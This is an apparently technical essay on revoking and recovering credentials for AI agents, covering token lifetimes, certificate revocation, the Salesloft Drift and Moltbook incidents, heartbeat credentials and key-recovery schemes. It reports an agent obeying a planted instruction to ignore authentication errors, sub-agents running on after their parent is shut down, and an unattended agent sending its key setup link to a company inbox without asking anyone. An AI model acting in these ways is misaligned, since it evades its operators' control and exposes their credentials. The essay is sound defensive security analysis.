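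Forged tokens are more dangerous than forged certificates in that an attacker can use them without intercepting anyone's traffic. The DigiNotar attacker had to intercept each victim's traffic, which in practice required influence over a country's networks, while Storm-0558 could send its tokens to Microsoft's mail service from anywhere. Forged agent credentials would mostly work like Storm-0558's tokens, since an agent presents its credential to a service on the open internet.

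Recovery, however, can be quicker. When a login provider replaces a signing key, its users log in again and receive new tokens. Agents that collect a new certificate every hour need even less help, provided the issuer distributes its new public key to every service that checks the certificates. As after a fraudulent help-desk reset, though, replacing the key does not remove anything lasting that an intruder created in the meantime, such as a static API key or a new administrator account.

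## Revocation: how long a stolen credential keeps working

Replacing an issuer's leaked signing key cancels every credential signed with it. Usually only one credential has leaked, and somebody has to cancel it while the rest keep working. The cancellation may take minutes or days to reach the services that accept the credential, and it never reaches some of them.

A thief can use a stolen credential until the owner detects the theft, someone decides to revoke the credential, and the revocation reaches the services and takes effect. Designers of revocation systems mostly work on the last of these delays, although the first is often the longest. Storm-0558 read Microsoft customers' mail for about a month before anyone noticed.

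### Exposure at ten actions a second

Many services check tokens offline. The service verifies the issuer's signature, reads the expiry time in the token and compares it with its own clock. It doesn't contact the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but the service can't learn that the issuer has revoked the token. Suppose the issuer creates a token with lifetime L at time t₀ and revokes it at time tᵣ, and the service's clock runs at most ε behind. After the revocation, the service may accept the token for up to

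(t₀ + L − tᵣ) + ε

which is the token's remaining lifetime plus the clock error.

Suppose a thief uses the purchasing assistant's token to perform ten actions a second. Even if the firm revokes the token just after its creation, a five-minute token allows 3,000 actions before it expires, and a one-hour token allows 36,000. A service whose clock is 30 seconds slow allows another 300. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that a 60-second delay in revocation, which hardly matters when the user is human, permits about 6,000 unauthorised calls by software that makes 100 a second.

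A short lifetime also protects a firm that never notices the theft, because a thief who copied only a five-minute token loses access within five minutes. This protection disappears if the thief also copied the credential that renews the token. The figures in the table are for a firm that takes two days to notice the theft and then revokes everything at once.

| What the thief copied | Longest access | Actions at ten a second |
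|---|---|---|
| Five-minute access token | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| One-hour access token | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| Five-minute access token and refresh token | 2 days and 5 minutes | 1,731,000 |
| One-hour access token and refresh token | 2 days and 1 hour | 1,764,000 |
| Static API key | 2 days | 1,728,000 |

A thief who has the refresh token can exchange it for a new access token every five minutes, so cutting the access token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the number of actions the thief can take by less than 2%. Workload certificates have a similar weakness. A thief who copies one to another computer can use it for the rest of the hour, but a thief who stays on the assistant's server can collect a new certificate every hour.

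Some issuers replace the refresh token each time a program uses it. If an old token is used again, they treat it as a sign of theft and cancel the whole series, including the thief's latest token. This detects the theft only after both parties have tried to refresh, so if an assistant sits idle over a weekend, the thief can keep access until it resumes.

A cap on daily actions limits the damage even when detection is slow. If the firm's suppliers together accept at most 20 orders a day from the assistant, two days of undetected access allow 40 orders, worth up to €80,000. That would be a painful loss for a twelve-person firm, but the firm might survive it.

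### Revocation lists and live status checks

Web certificates have long had the same problem, and they last for months instead of minutes. CAs developed two ways to tell browsers that a certificate has been revoked. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates that a CA has revoked, which the browser downloads and searches. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead asks the CA's server about one certificate and gets a signed answer. Lists can be large, while live checks delay the page and reveal to the CA which sites a person visits. In a variant called stapling, the website fetches the signed answer and sends it with its certificate.

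Browser makers also had to decide what to do when a certificate status check got no answer. Most chose to accept the certificate, a policy called soft-fail, because otherwise a CA's broken server would make thousands of healthy websites look broken, and users would blame the browser. But an attacker positioned between the victim and the site to exploit a stolen certificate can usually block the status check too, so some browser developers concluded that the check added no security.

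*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) measured how badly the system worked. It used 74 scans of the internet made between October 2013 and March 2015, which yielded about 5.1 million valid website certificates. CAs had revoked more than 8% of them. That share was probably lower in quieter years, because the scans cover April 2014, when the Heartbleed bug in a widely used encryption library led many sites to replace their keys. Almost 1% of the certificates that sites were still using had been revoked.

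The researchers then tested 30 browser and operating system combinations against 244 certificate set-ups. No mobile browser checked for revocation at all. On desktops, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it could not find out whether the certificate had been revoked. Chrome came with a short list of revocations chosen by Google, which covered 0.35% of the total. Download size was part of the reason browsers checked so little, since the revocation list for a typical certificate was 51 KB and the largest was 76 MB. Liu and colleagues also describe a deadlock in which site administrators saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because administrators rarely revoked.

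### CRLite and shorter certificate lifetimes

Firefox now does much better. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes the system, which Mozilla turned on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, in 2025. Firefox downloads a compressed set of all revoked certificates that appear in the public logs, refreshes it every 12 hours and searches it locally, so the check doesn't reveal which sites a person visits. Compressed sets like this normally flag a few valid certificates as revoked. Mozilla uses the public logs to find these errors in advance and adds a second structure that corrects them.

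Firefox's revocation download averages 300 KB a day, about a thousandth of what downloading the CAs' full lists daily would take. Chrome's selection takes 600 KB and includes about 35,000 of roughly four million revocations (1%). Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably pick out the important revocations, since CAs give no reason for about half of them. Firefox 142 then dropped live checks for ordinary certificates.

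CAs are giving up live checks as well. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives users' privacy as the main reason, along with the effort of running a service that had handled about 340 billion requests a month. Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, set 1 May 2026 as the date for removing OCSP support (*October 2025*, 2025).

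The industry has also decided to rely more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree rules for web certificates, voted without opposition to shorten the maximum lifetime of those certificates, then 398 days. According to *Shorter certificates are coming*, the limit falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days a year later and 47 days in March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) says revocation fails because several parties must each act in time, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

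McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation an "unreliable system" that can leave people exposed to a stolen 90-day certificate until it expires. Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, but they are optional because many site owners have not automated renewal. The default is still 90 days, which Let's Encrypt plans to cut to 45 by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

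Short lifetimes work better for web certificates than for tokens issued with a refresh token. Renewing a certificate means passing the domain check again, which a thief who has copied only the old private key can't do. The same ballot strengthens this protection by cutting how long a CA may reuse an earlier domain check from 398 days to 10. A thief who controls the web server can still pass the check and renew.

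These improvements mostly don't reach agents. Ochtman notes in *Upki* that Linux programs other than browsers don't check for revoked certificates, while Windows and macOS have system services for it. The purchasing assistant's server probably runs Linux, so the assistant could accept a supplier's stolen certificate weeks after the supplier revoked it. The upki project, funded by Canonical, the maker of Ubuntu Linux, is meant to give such programs Mozilla's revocation data. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026) describes an experimental July release that fetches the data every two hours. The aim is to include upki by default in Ubuntu 26.10. Programs that override the system's standard certificate checks will need separate changes.

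### DigiCert's mass revocation in 2024

Deciding to revoke can take longer than revoking, as DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, found in the summer of 2024. In some domain checks that used DNS records, it had omitted the underscore that the rules require before the random value to keep it from colliding with a real domain name. DigiCert (2024) concluded that the affected certificates lacked proper proof of control. SANS, a security training organisation, puts the number of affected certificates at 83,267, belonging to 6,807 customers and making up about 0.4% of DigiCert's total. It considers the error relatively minor and very unlikely to cause harm.

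The CA/Browser Forum's rules nevertheless required revocation within 24 hours. DigiCert told customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July that it would meet that deadline. Alegeus Technologies, a health industry company, went to court, and at 19:01 on 30 July a judge granted a temporary restraining order barring DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. Less than an hour later, DigiCert postponed the revocation for up to 120 hours. It had also heard from operators of critical infrastructure who could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting services. DigiCert revoked the last of the affected certificates at about 19:30 on 3 August, about 117 hours after its first warning.

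A day's notice was too short for customers who installed certificates by hand, although the Forum's rules had always implied that they could replace a certificate within 24 hours. DigiCert also had reason to fear delay, because Google had announced the removal of Entrust about a month earlier, partly because Entrust had been slow to revoke certificates (*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*, 2024).

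The court order would have been much more troubling if a thief had held the keys. A judge who hears only from a customer facing an outage may freeze a revocation that protects other people, who aren't in court. The same conflict could arise if the marketplace wanted to revoke the credentials of 5,000 firms' purchasing agents after a leak. Some firms would lose a day's trading and might prefer to risk theft.

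### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 attackers made large-scale use of tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift talks to visitors on its customers' websites and records sales leads in each customer's account at Salesforce, a large provider of customer databases. It kept the OAuth tokens that gave it access to these accounts.

According to Salesloft, which hired Mandiant to investigate, the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's threat intelligence team reported that they used these tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. Google's analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, including security companies such as Cloudflare, Zscaler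 and Palo Alto Networks. On 9 August the attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a few Google Workspace mailboxes.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. Several parties could have acted earlier:

| Party | What it could revoke | Why it was hard to act |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | Drift's tokens for every customer, with Salesforce's help | It first had to notice that attackers had its tokens |
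| Salesforce | Any token it had issued | The requests carried valid tokens belonging to an approved application |
| A customer's administrator | That customer's connection to Drift | The only signs were unusual queries and network addresses in the logs |

Better passwords or second factors would not have prevented the theft, because the attackers used connections that customers had already approved. Short-lived access tokens didn't help either, because Drift also stored the refresh tokens.

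Revoking the tokens didn't end the danger, because the attackers had searched the stolen records for other credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords that people had typed into support requests. Cloudflare, which learned of the theft only on 23 August, found 104 of its API tokens in the copied data and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. Each organisation had to find and revoke such credentials separately.

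### Revoking an agent that has delegated to others

Cancelling an agent's credential may leave its sub-agents running. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that launches 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token. The assistant starts writing faulty code and its operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep installing the code until their tokens expire. At ten actions a second each, they could perform 1.8 million actions in that hour.

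Cancelling everything that descends from a revoked agent is correct when each agent has only one superior. *VERA* (2026) deals with agents that have several, using a graph with an arrow for each delegation. Suppose the kitchen firm has a price-checking agent that works for both the purchasing assistant and a bookkeeping agent. If the firm revokes the purchasing assistant, cancelling the price checker's credential would disrupt the bookkeeping. Leaving the credential alone would let the price checker continue work that the purchasing assistant no longer had the authority to assign. *VERA* instead revokes the single delegation, and an agent keeps working if another valid chain of authority supports it. Certificate revocation lists can't do this because they cancel credentials rather than individual delegations. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) takes the same approach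 to agents with long tasks, removing the withdrawn authority while independently authorised work continues.

Revocation is harder still when operators copy and restore agents. If the firm restores its assistant from last week's backup, the backup may bring back permissions the firm has revoked since then. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes numbering each generation of an agent and blocking old authority from returning after a rollback.

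Revocation can also take longer to have legal effect. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, under common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation. The kitchen firm might therefore owe a supplier for parts that its revoked assistant ordered that night. To avoid this, the firm would have to notify every supplier as well as the issuer. The paper proposes sending the revocation to each counterparty automatically, so that the counterparty's system refuses the order.

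### Heartbeat credentials

Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, proposes to make permission lapse unless someone keeps renewing it. The scheme, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, works as follows with its recommended settings:

1. A parent agent creates a key and a credential for each child. The credential contains a fingerprint that ties the child's name to the parent's public heartbeat key.
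2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends the result, called a heartbeat, to its children.
3. When a child calls a service, the service sends a random number. The child signs it together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is no more than three periods old by its own clock, that the parent signed it, that the child's credential belongs to that parent, and that the child's own signature is valid.

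If the operator stops the parent, no new heartbeats appear and every child soon fails the check. No revocation message has to reach anyone. The longest time that a child can keep working is

W ≤ Wₘₐₓ + Δh + ε

where Wₘₐₓ is the maximum age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), Δh is the interval between heartbeats (ten seconds) and ε is the clock error. With accurate clocks this comes to 40 seconds, or 400 actions at ten a second.

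Measured delays came close to the formula, for example 39.2 seconds against a limit of 40. Deochake also ran five agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and killed their parent. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds before the test ended and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. In another test, an agent followed a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and kept trying, but the service refused all ten of its calls. Heartbeats made the tasks take 0.71% longer.

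Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing 40 seconds with an hour. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. One test with a child of a child took 8.16 seconds, over the stated limit of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass, and small timing errors may well explain the excess.

The scheme has more serious limits, most of which Deochake acknowledges. It shortens only the last of the three delays, because someone still has to notice the problem and stop the parent. A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, just as a thief with a refresh token can keep renewing access. The design therefore assumes that protected hardware holds the key. The services also need reasonably accurate clocks, because a clock that is 30 seconds slow stretches the delay to 70 seconds.

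The algorithm also seems weak when the operator wants to cut off just one child. Deochake's method is to stop sending that child heartbeats. But all of a parent's children get the same heartbeat, so a sibling could pass it on, and the service would accept it. The method is safe only if the cut-off child can't get a heartbeat from anyone else, which is doubtful where agents forward heartbeats to one another, one of Deochake's suggested delivery methods.

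Services also refuse honest agents when heartbeats get lost. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of messages, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts, and sending each heartbeat by two separate paths cut this to 0.01%. When simulated agents forwarded heartbeats to only three random others, the heartbeats never reached about 11% of agents, and services refused all of those agents.

### When a revocation is complete

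A firm that sends a revocation message needs to know when the revocation has taken full effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation (C0), queues a message (C1) and gets an acknowledgment (C2). The receiving system then stores the message (C3). Next, the gateways, programs that decide whether to let an agent's calls through to its tools, start refusing the credential (C4). At the last stage (C5), the agent's calls have no further effects during a set observation period.

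The researchers prove that nobody can tell from the first four stages, C0 to C3, alone whether the revocation worked. Two systems can be identical through these stages but have different outcomes. In one, every gateway receives the instruction. In the other, the connection to one gateway breaks after the receiver has stored the message, and the agent keeps working through that gateway. Any rule that uses only these stages and declares success in the first system will wrongly declare it in the second.

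They tested this on 16 rented machines with eight gateways, divided between two receivers. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 test calls. The team then cut the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The issuer still recorded a successful delivery, but 112 of the 225 calls went through, and each created a file or a database entry. This happened in all 30 rounds and again in a second set-up. Once the team restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. The researchers had assigned those 112 calls to the cut-off gateways, so the result shows what a broken connection does but not how often connections break.

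Another test used an AI agent that chose its own actions in ten tasks with files and databases. After a successful revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault in place, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. The agent completed only four of its 60 runs correctly by the benchmark's own test, so it doesn't represent a capable agent well, although an agent that fails its tasks can still do damage.

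The researchers also wrote a monitoring program that reports success only when every gateway has confirmed the change and an independent check finds no later effects. The program was right in eight prepared cases, while a rule that treated storing the message as proof was wrong in seven of them. Because the researchers chose the cases, the results show what the program is designed to catch more than how it would perform elsewhere. The program also covers only the gateways on its list. If the kitchen firm has forgotten that an old supplier still accepts the assistant's token, the program can report success while the supplier keeps taking orders.

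Heartbeats could close the gap for an unreachable gateway, because the gateway would refuse the agent once the heartbeats stopped, even if no revocation message arrived. But the gateway must already be running the heartbeat check, and the agent has to stop whenever the heartbeats are late.

### False revocation as an attack

Faster and more automatic revocation is also more useful to someone who wants to shut down a rival's agent. In 2017 the journalist Hanno Böck tested how CAs check reports of stolen keys by making fake private keys for certificates on test domains and reporting them as leaked. Comodo noticed that its key was fake, but Symantec revoked the certificate. A CA can avoid this mistake by checking that the reported key produces a signature that matches the certificate.

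Attackers can also abuse revocation in agent schemes. *TessIndex* (2026) describes a registry that can automatically deactivate an agent's entry after a validated report of malicious behaviour. A competitor might file such reports against the purchasing assistant, and whether the assistant is deactivated would then depend on how the registry validates them. An attacker who controls only the network can achieve the same effect as revocation by blocking an agent's heartbeats for 40 seconds.

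*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a counter that goes up with every signature. If a service receives a number that hasn't gone up, it assumes a copy of the key is in use and revokes the credential. The service checks the signature first, so someone without the key can't trigger the revocation. A thief with a copy can, and the legitimate agent then loses access too, but this is better than letting the thief continue. The proposal also calls for destroying an agent's keys when the company's login system revokes the session behind them. An intruder in that system could therefore destroy many keys at once, and undoing the revocations there would not restore them.

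False alarms can do as much damage as malicious reports. The company in the earlier example has 200 agents and has one key stolen in an average year. If an automatic alarm wrongly flags each agent on one day in a thousand, it will raise 73 false alarms a year. If the company permanently revoked the credential after every alarm, it would replace 73 good keys for each stolen one.

Separating suspension from permanent revocation avoids much of this. AWS, for example, lets an administrator deactivate a key and reactivate it later. An organization could let an alarm or any employee suspend an agent for an hour, but require an administrator or a message signed with the agent's own key to revoke it permanently. Accepting the signed message is safe because only the key's owner or a thief could have signed it, and the key should stop working in either case.

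An attacker may also want the assistant's key revoked, because the firm must then go through recovery to get a new one, and the attacker can request one too. This applies even if the key sits in hardware that nobody can copy. The marketplace's records will show that the account has just lost its key, which supports the attacker's request.

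## Replacing a lost key without handing the identity to a thief

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch, had to replace every agent's key within a week of opening. It launched on 28 January 2026 and gave each agent an API key as its only proof of identity. On 31 January, two groups of researchers independently found that anyone could read and change the site's database. The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the database held about 1.5 million agent keys. It also held the codes that owners had used to claim their agents, so those codes could no longer prove ownership. Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz made contact.

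The usual response to such a leak is to cancel every exposed key and issue new ones. Jamieson O'Reilly, the other researcher, warned that this would lock out every legitimate owner, because Moltbook had no login page for people and no password reset. According to BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent*, O'Reilly suggested that Moltbook either let each agent exchange its old key for a new one during a grace period or email new keys to the owners.

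Neither would have worked well. A thief who had copied the old keys could have exchanged them before the owners did. Email would have reached only a minority of owners. Wiz found that 29,631 of the roughly 35,000 exposed addresses belonged to people who had signed up for a different product, which leaves about 5,400 addresses for some 17,000 owners. Reuters, cited by NHIMG, a group that tracks breaches of machine identities, put the number of owners with exposed addresses at more than 6,000. By either count, about two-thirds of owners had no address on file. An intruder might also have changed some of the addresses on file while the database was open.

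Moltbook reset the keys anyway. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a 44-hour shutdown, after which someone had to reconfigure each agent by hand, and the news site VKTR also reports a forced reset. NHIMG found no confirmation of a reset in the accounts it reviewed, but an owner on GitHub had by then asked for a new key because the old one had stopped working after the security patch.

Nobody has counted how many agents the reset cut off for good. Li found that of 629 agents that had posted at regular, machine-like intervals early on, 474 (75.4%) never posted again. That figure probably overstates the reset's effect, because the early period seems to run past the restart and Li suspects that many of these agents were abandoned experiments. Li also gives conflicting accounts of which agents came back first. In one, they were mostly agents with a person closely involved, since 87.7%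 of those posting in the first six hours posted irregularly. In the other, agents running on a timer resumed first because they needed no reconfiguration, which can't be right if every key had stopped working.

### A proposed fix for "identity deadlock"

On Moltbook, a person claimed an agent by posting a code from their X account, and each X account could claim only one agent. An owner who lost the agent's key therefore couldn't register a replacement. Some owners were already stuck before the reset. One had lost the key while first claiming the agent, and supported itsHaddad's proposal to let agents delete themselves, hoping to start again under the same name. The proposal would not have helped, because the deletion request had to include the missing key.

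On 2 February a contributor to Moltbook's public code, hephaestus-forge-clawbot, wrote that dozens of agents were in "identity deadlock". The contributor listed nine complaints, so "dozens" is an estimate, though most people who lose access to a week-old account probably never file a complaint. The proposed remedy had four steps:

1. Anyone enters the agent's name and receives a recovery link that works for an hour.
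2. The owner opens the link and logs in to X.
3. Moltbook compares that X account with the one that originally claimed the agent.
4. If they match, Moltbook shows the owner a new key and cancels the old one immediately.

An earlier version by bablu4195-1 (2026) had the same outline but a serious flaw. It took the owner's X identity from the request, so an attacker could have posed as the owner by typing in their details. Instagram's recovery tool and ServiceNow's chatbot failed in much the same way, by treating something the requester supplied as proof. hephaestus-forge-clawbot's version accepted only an identity that X had confirmed, and limited each network address to three requests an hour.

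The improved version gives the agent to whoever controls the X account. A stolen phone number can be enough to take over that account, as the fraud against the SEC showed. The improved version has no waiting period and sends no warning, so a working agent's key would suddenly stop working. A reviewer of the code, itself an AI agent, suggested emailing the owner after each recovery. That was sensible, but the owners in deadlock had no email address on file.

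Moltbook doesn't appear to have adopted either version. bablu4195-1 asked it to approve the first and apparently got no answer. The second covered only the server side, and the web pages still had to be written. Moltbook built an owner's dashboard instead. Under its later instructions to agents, which gagan3221 copied in *moltbook*, new owners confirm an email address before posting the code on X. The owner can then log in by email and generate a new key at any time.

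Existing agents had to add an owner's email address afterwards. The agent sends the address to Moltbook, and the owner follows an emailed link and proves control of the X account. Requiring both is an improvement, because a thief with a copied key could submit an address but couldn't pass the X check. The instructions list losing the key as a reason to use this procedure, but the agent needs the key to start it, so owners who were already locked out would need some other way in.

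Two published sessions of one unattended agent show how hard it is to add recovery details late. In ChatBotKit's *Moltbook Integration and Troubleshooting*, Moltbook refuses nearly everything the agent tries until the agent's owner sets up the dashboard. The agent has no address to give, so it stops. In ChatBotKit's *Moltbook Agent Heartbeat and Owner Setup*, the same agent meets the same refusal and, without asking anyone, sends the setup link to the company's general "info" inbox, which would then help control the agent's key.

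### What a service can know about a loss

A service can't tell a real loss from a false claim, so it can either refuse every request for a new key, as some agent registries do, or rely on evidence the owner set up before the loss. In the second case, it has to decide which evidence counts, how many people or keys must agree, and how long to allow for objections.

Agents make the last decision harder. Recovery for people relies heavily on warnings, because someone who gets an unexpected message about a new password will usually react. An agent may run for months without anyone reading its mail. But software can check a public record every minute, so designs that rely on such checks suit agents better than designs that rely on warnings.

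### Spare keys enrolled in advance

The simplest arrangement is to register two keys at enrollment. The kitchen firm could keep the purchasing assistant's everyday key on the server and a spare in a hardware device in the office safe. If the server fails, the administrator uses the spare to sign a request for a new everyday key, as in an ordinary key rotation, and no clerk has to judge whether the request is genuine.

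If the two keys have equal powers, a thief who steals either can use it to remove the other. Ordinary API keys have a similar weakness even without a spare. *rotate_api_key*, by bbriggs1990, documents a tool that lets an agent replace its own key and immediately cancel the old one. CueAPI's *Key Recovery* describes the same function at another small service. The function is meant for owners who suspect a leak, but a thief who has copied the key can call it first and lock the owner out. Under the rules in *rotate_api_key*, the owner can then regain access only if they had already registered an email address.

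The remedy is to give the two keys different powers. The everyday key can place orders but can't change the list of keys, and the spare can change the list but can't place orders. A thief who breaks into the server then can't take control of the identity. This suits an unattended agent because it doesn't depend on a notice or a deadline, although someone still has to fetch the spare from the safe.

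Spare keys also help in a mass leak, provided they are public-key pairs. If a service stores only public keys, someone who reads its database can't use what they find to impersonate an agent. With this design, intruders might still have changed entries in Moltbook's database, but owners could have signed in with the keys they already held. Even with API keys, Moltbook could have stored only a hash of each one, as NHIMG recommends.

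### Committing to the next key beforehand

Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI), an identity system that Samuel Smith designed in 2019, builds the separation of powers into the identity itself. Its method, pre-rotation, works as follows for the purchasing assistant:

1. The firm generates two key pairs, A and B. It publishes A's public key and a hash of B's public key. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the original but nobody can work back from.
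2. The assistant signs its orders with A. B's private key stays in the safe.
3. When the firm loses A or suspects theft, it publishes B's public key, together with a hash of a new key C, and signs the announcement with B.
4. The marketplace hashes B's public key and compares the result with the fingerprint published in step 1. If they match, it accepts B in place of A.

A thief who has copied A can place orders until step 3 but can't replace the key, because that requires B's private key. The hash also hides B's public key until the firm needs it, so until then even a future machine that could derive private keys from public ones couldn't derive B's.

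The method needs no help desk, so an impostor has no clerk to deceive, but an honest owner has no one to ask for help. If the firm loses both keys, the identity is gone. If it loses only B, the assistant keeps working, but the firm can never change keys again and may not find out until A leaks. A careful owner therefore checks the safe from time to time. KERI also lets an owner commit to several next keys and require only some of them for the next change.

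Someone who controls the keys could show one history to the marketplace and another to a supplier. To catch this, KERI has the owner appoint witnesses, which are independent servers that sign the first version they see of each announcement. Anyone can then compare what the witnesses signed. For a twelve-person firm, finding several reliable witnesses is probably harder than generating the keys.

Pre-rotation is the best of these designs for an owner who is away. If a thief takes A on the first day of the firm's summer closure, the firm will have unauthorised orders to dispute, but the administrator can still take the identity back two weeks later. A single intrusion would give a thief both keys if B were stored on the assistant's server, which is tempting because the assistant could then change keys automatically.

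### Ranked keys and a period for reversal

Bluesky, a social network, developed a more forgiving scheme called did:plc for its account identifiers. A public directory logs each account's changes. The account lists one to five rotation keys in order of rank, and any of them can sign a change, including a change to the list. A key of higher rank can cancel the change and everything that followed from it, but only within 72 hours.

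Suppose the kitchen firm keeps the first key in its safe, and a hosting company holds the second for routine maintenance. If a thief steals the host's key on Friday at 18:00 and removes the firm's key from the list, the firm can reverse this until Monday at 18:00. An administrator who notices on Monday morning has most of a working day to act. If Monday is a public holiday and nobody notices until Tuesday, the thief keeps the account. Marks & Spencer took two days to notice its intruders over Easter, a delay that would have left the kitchen firm one day to respond.

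The ranking handles more cases than a single key. Of the 16 scenarios described earlier for two credentials, the owner wins the four in which the first key is safe and the one in which the first key is lost and the second is safe. That makes five, compared with four under a rule that ignores the second key and a theoretical maximum of six. The ranking fails in the sixth, where the first key has leaked and the second is safe. The firm still has both keys and the thief has only the first, but the first outranks the second, so the thief can cancel anything the firm does with the second.

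The scheme also depends on the directory. Its operator can't forge a signature, but it records when each change arrives, so it could decide a dispute by holding back an objection until after the 72-hour window closed. The scheme also protects only owners who hold a high-ranking key. On Bluesky, the hosting company normally manages the rotation keys, and a user who wants one has to add it.

For an unattended agent, a small monitoring program can read the public log every few minutes and phone the administrator when something changes. The program shouldn't be able to cancel the change itself, since that would mean keeping the first key online. A longer cancellation period would help owners who go on holiday, but suppliers would then have to treat every legitimate key change as provisional for weeks.

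### Splitting a key among several people

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among n people so that any t of them can rebuild it, while t − 1 of them learn nothing about it. When t is 2, this works because two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't.

Take a secret of 11 and three people, any two of whom should be enough. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line f(x) = 11 + 5x, which passes through the secret at x = 0:

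- the first person gets f(1) = 16
- the second gets f(2) = 21, which leaves 4
- the third gets f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

If the first and third people meet, they can calculate that the line changes by 9 − 16 = −7 over two steps. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from 16 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. The second person alone knows only that the line passes through 4 at x = 2. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 16, so that person knows no more about the secret than an outsider.

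For a threshold of t, the owner uses a curve with t − 1 random coefficients instead of a line. Any t points (xᵢ, yᵢ) then give the secret through

s = Σ yᵢ ∏ xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where the product runs over every other point j, and the division is also modular. A real key needs a prime of nearly 80 digits in place of 17.

Shamir's method rebuilds the same key, so it recovers a lost key but doesn't stop a thief who already has a copy. During recovery, the whole key also exists briefly on one computer. A false share spoils the result unless the owner used a later variant that lets people check shares. The firm would do better to split the key in its safe than the assistant's everyday key.

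### Guardians who approve a new key

The chosen people, called guardians, can have keys of their own and the power to approve a replacement for the owner's key, instead of holding pieces of it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for this design, social recovery, in 2021. The owner uses one everyday key, and a majority of the guardians can tell the wallet to accept a different one. Because the new key replaces the old one, this works after a theft as well as a loss.

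Requiring more approvals makes it harder for a thief to take over the identity but more likely that the firm will be locked out. Suppose the firm names five guardians, including its accountant and its lawyer. For illustration, assume each guardian independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the firm needs help and a 2% chance of believing an impostor.

| Approvals needed | Honest firm can't get enough | Impostor gets enough |
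|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.00008% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | almost never |

Requiring approval from three of five guardians is reasonable, but the guardians are probably less independent than assumed in the table. Someone who has taken over the administrator's email account can send all five the same persuasive request. Guardians are also out of practice, since a request may come only once in five years, and by then some will have changed phones and lost their own keys.

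Other agents could serve as guardians and would answer at any hour. But if all five ran on the same model, one well-written lie might persuade them all, and the thief's chance of success would rise from 0.008% toward 2%. The firm could use one or two agents to notice requests quickly and leave the approvals to people.

### Waiting periods with notice

A service with no backup keys on file can still announce a recovery request and wait for objections, though where it sends the notice matters more than how long it waits. A few of the websites that Amft and colleagues tested announced requests and waited in this way.

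When someone claims that an agent has lost its key, the best place to check may be the agent itself, since an objection signed with the key shows that the key isn't lost. A marketplace might not even need to ask, because somebody evidently still has a key that signed an order five minutes ago. Silence is weaker evidence, since the agent may have lost its key or an attacker may have knocked its server offline before filing the claim.

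Allowing automatic objections also lets a thief with a copy of the key object to the firm's genuine request and block it forever. An objection should therefore stop the quick procedure and send the dispute to a stronger check, and the marketplace should freeze the account's balance during that check.

When the key really is lost, only people can object to a false claim, and the attacker chooses when to file it. Suppose the firm closes for two weeks each summer and the marketplace waits seven days for objections. A claim filed on a random day has about a 2% chance of having its whole waiting period fall within the closure, because this happens for only 8 of the 365 possible filing days. But an attacker who has read the holiday notice on the firm's website will file on one of those days.

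The delay also keeps the honest firm from purchasing for a week. To reduce the disruption, the marketplace could immediately issue a provisional key that works only for small prepaid orders, and withhold the credit terms and the €6,000 balance until the delay ends.

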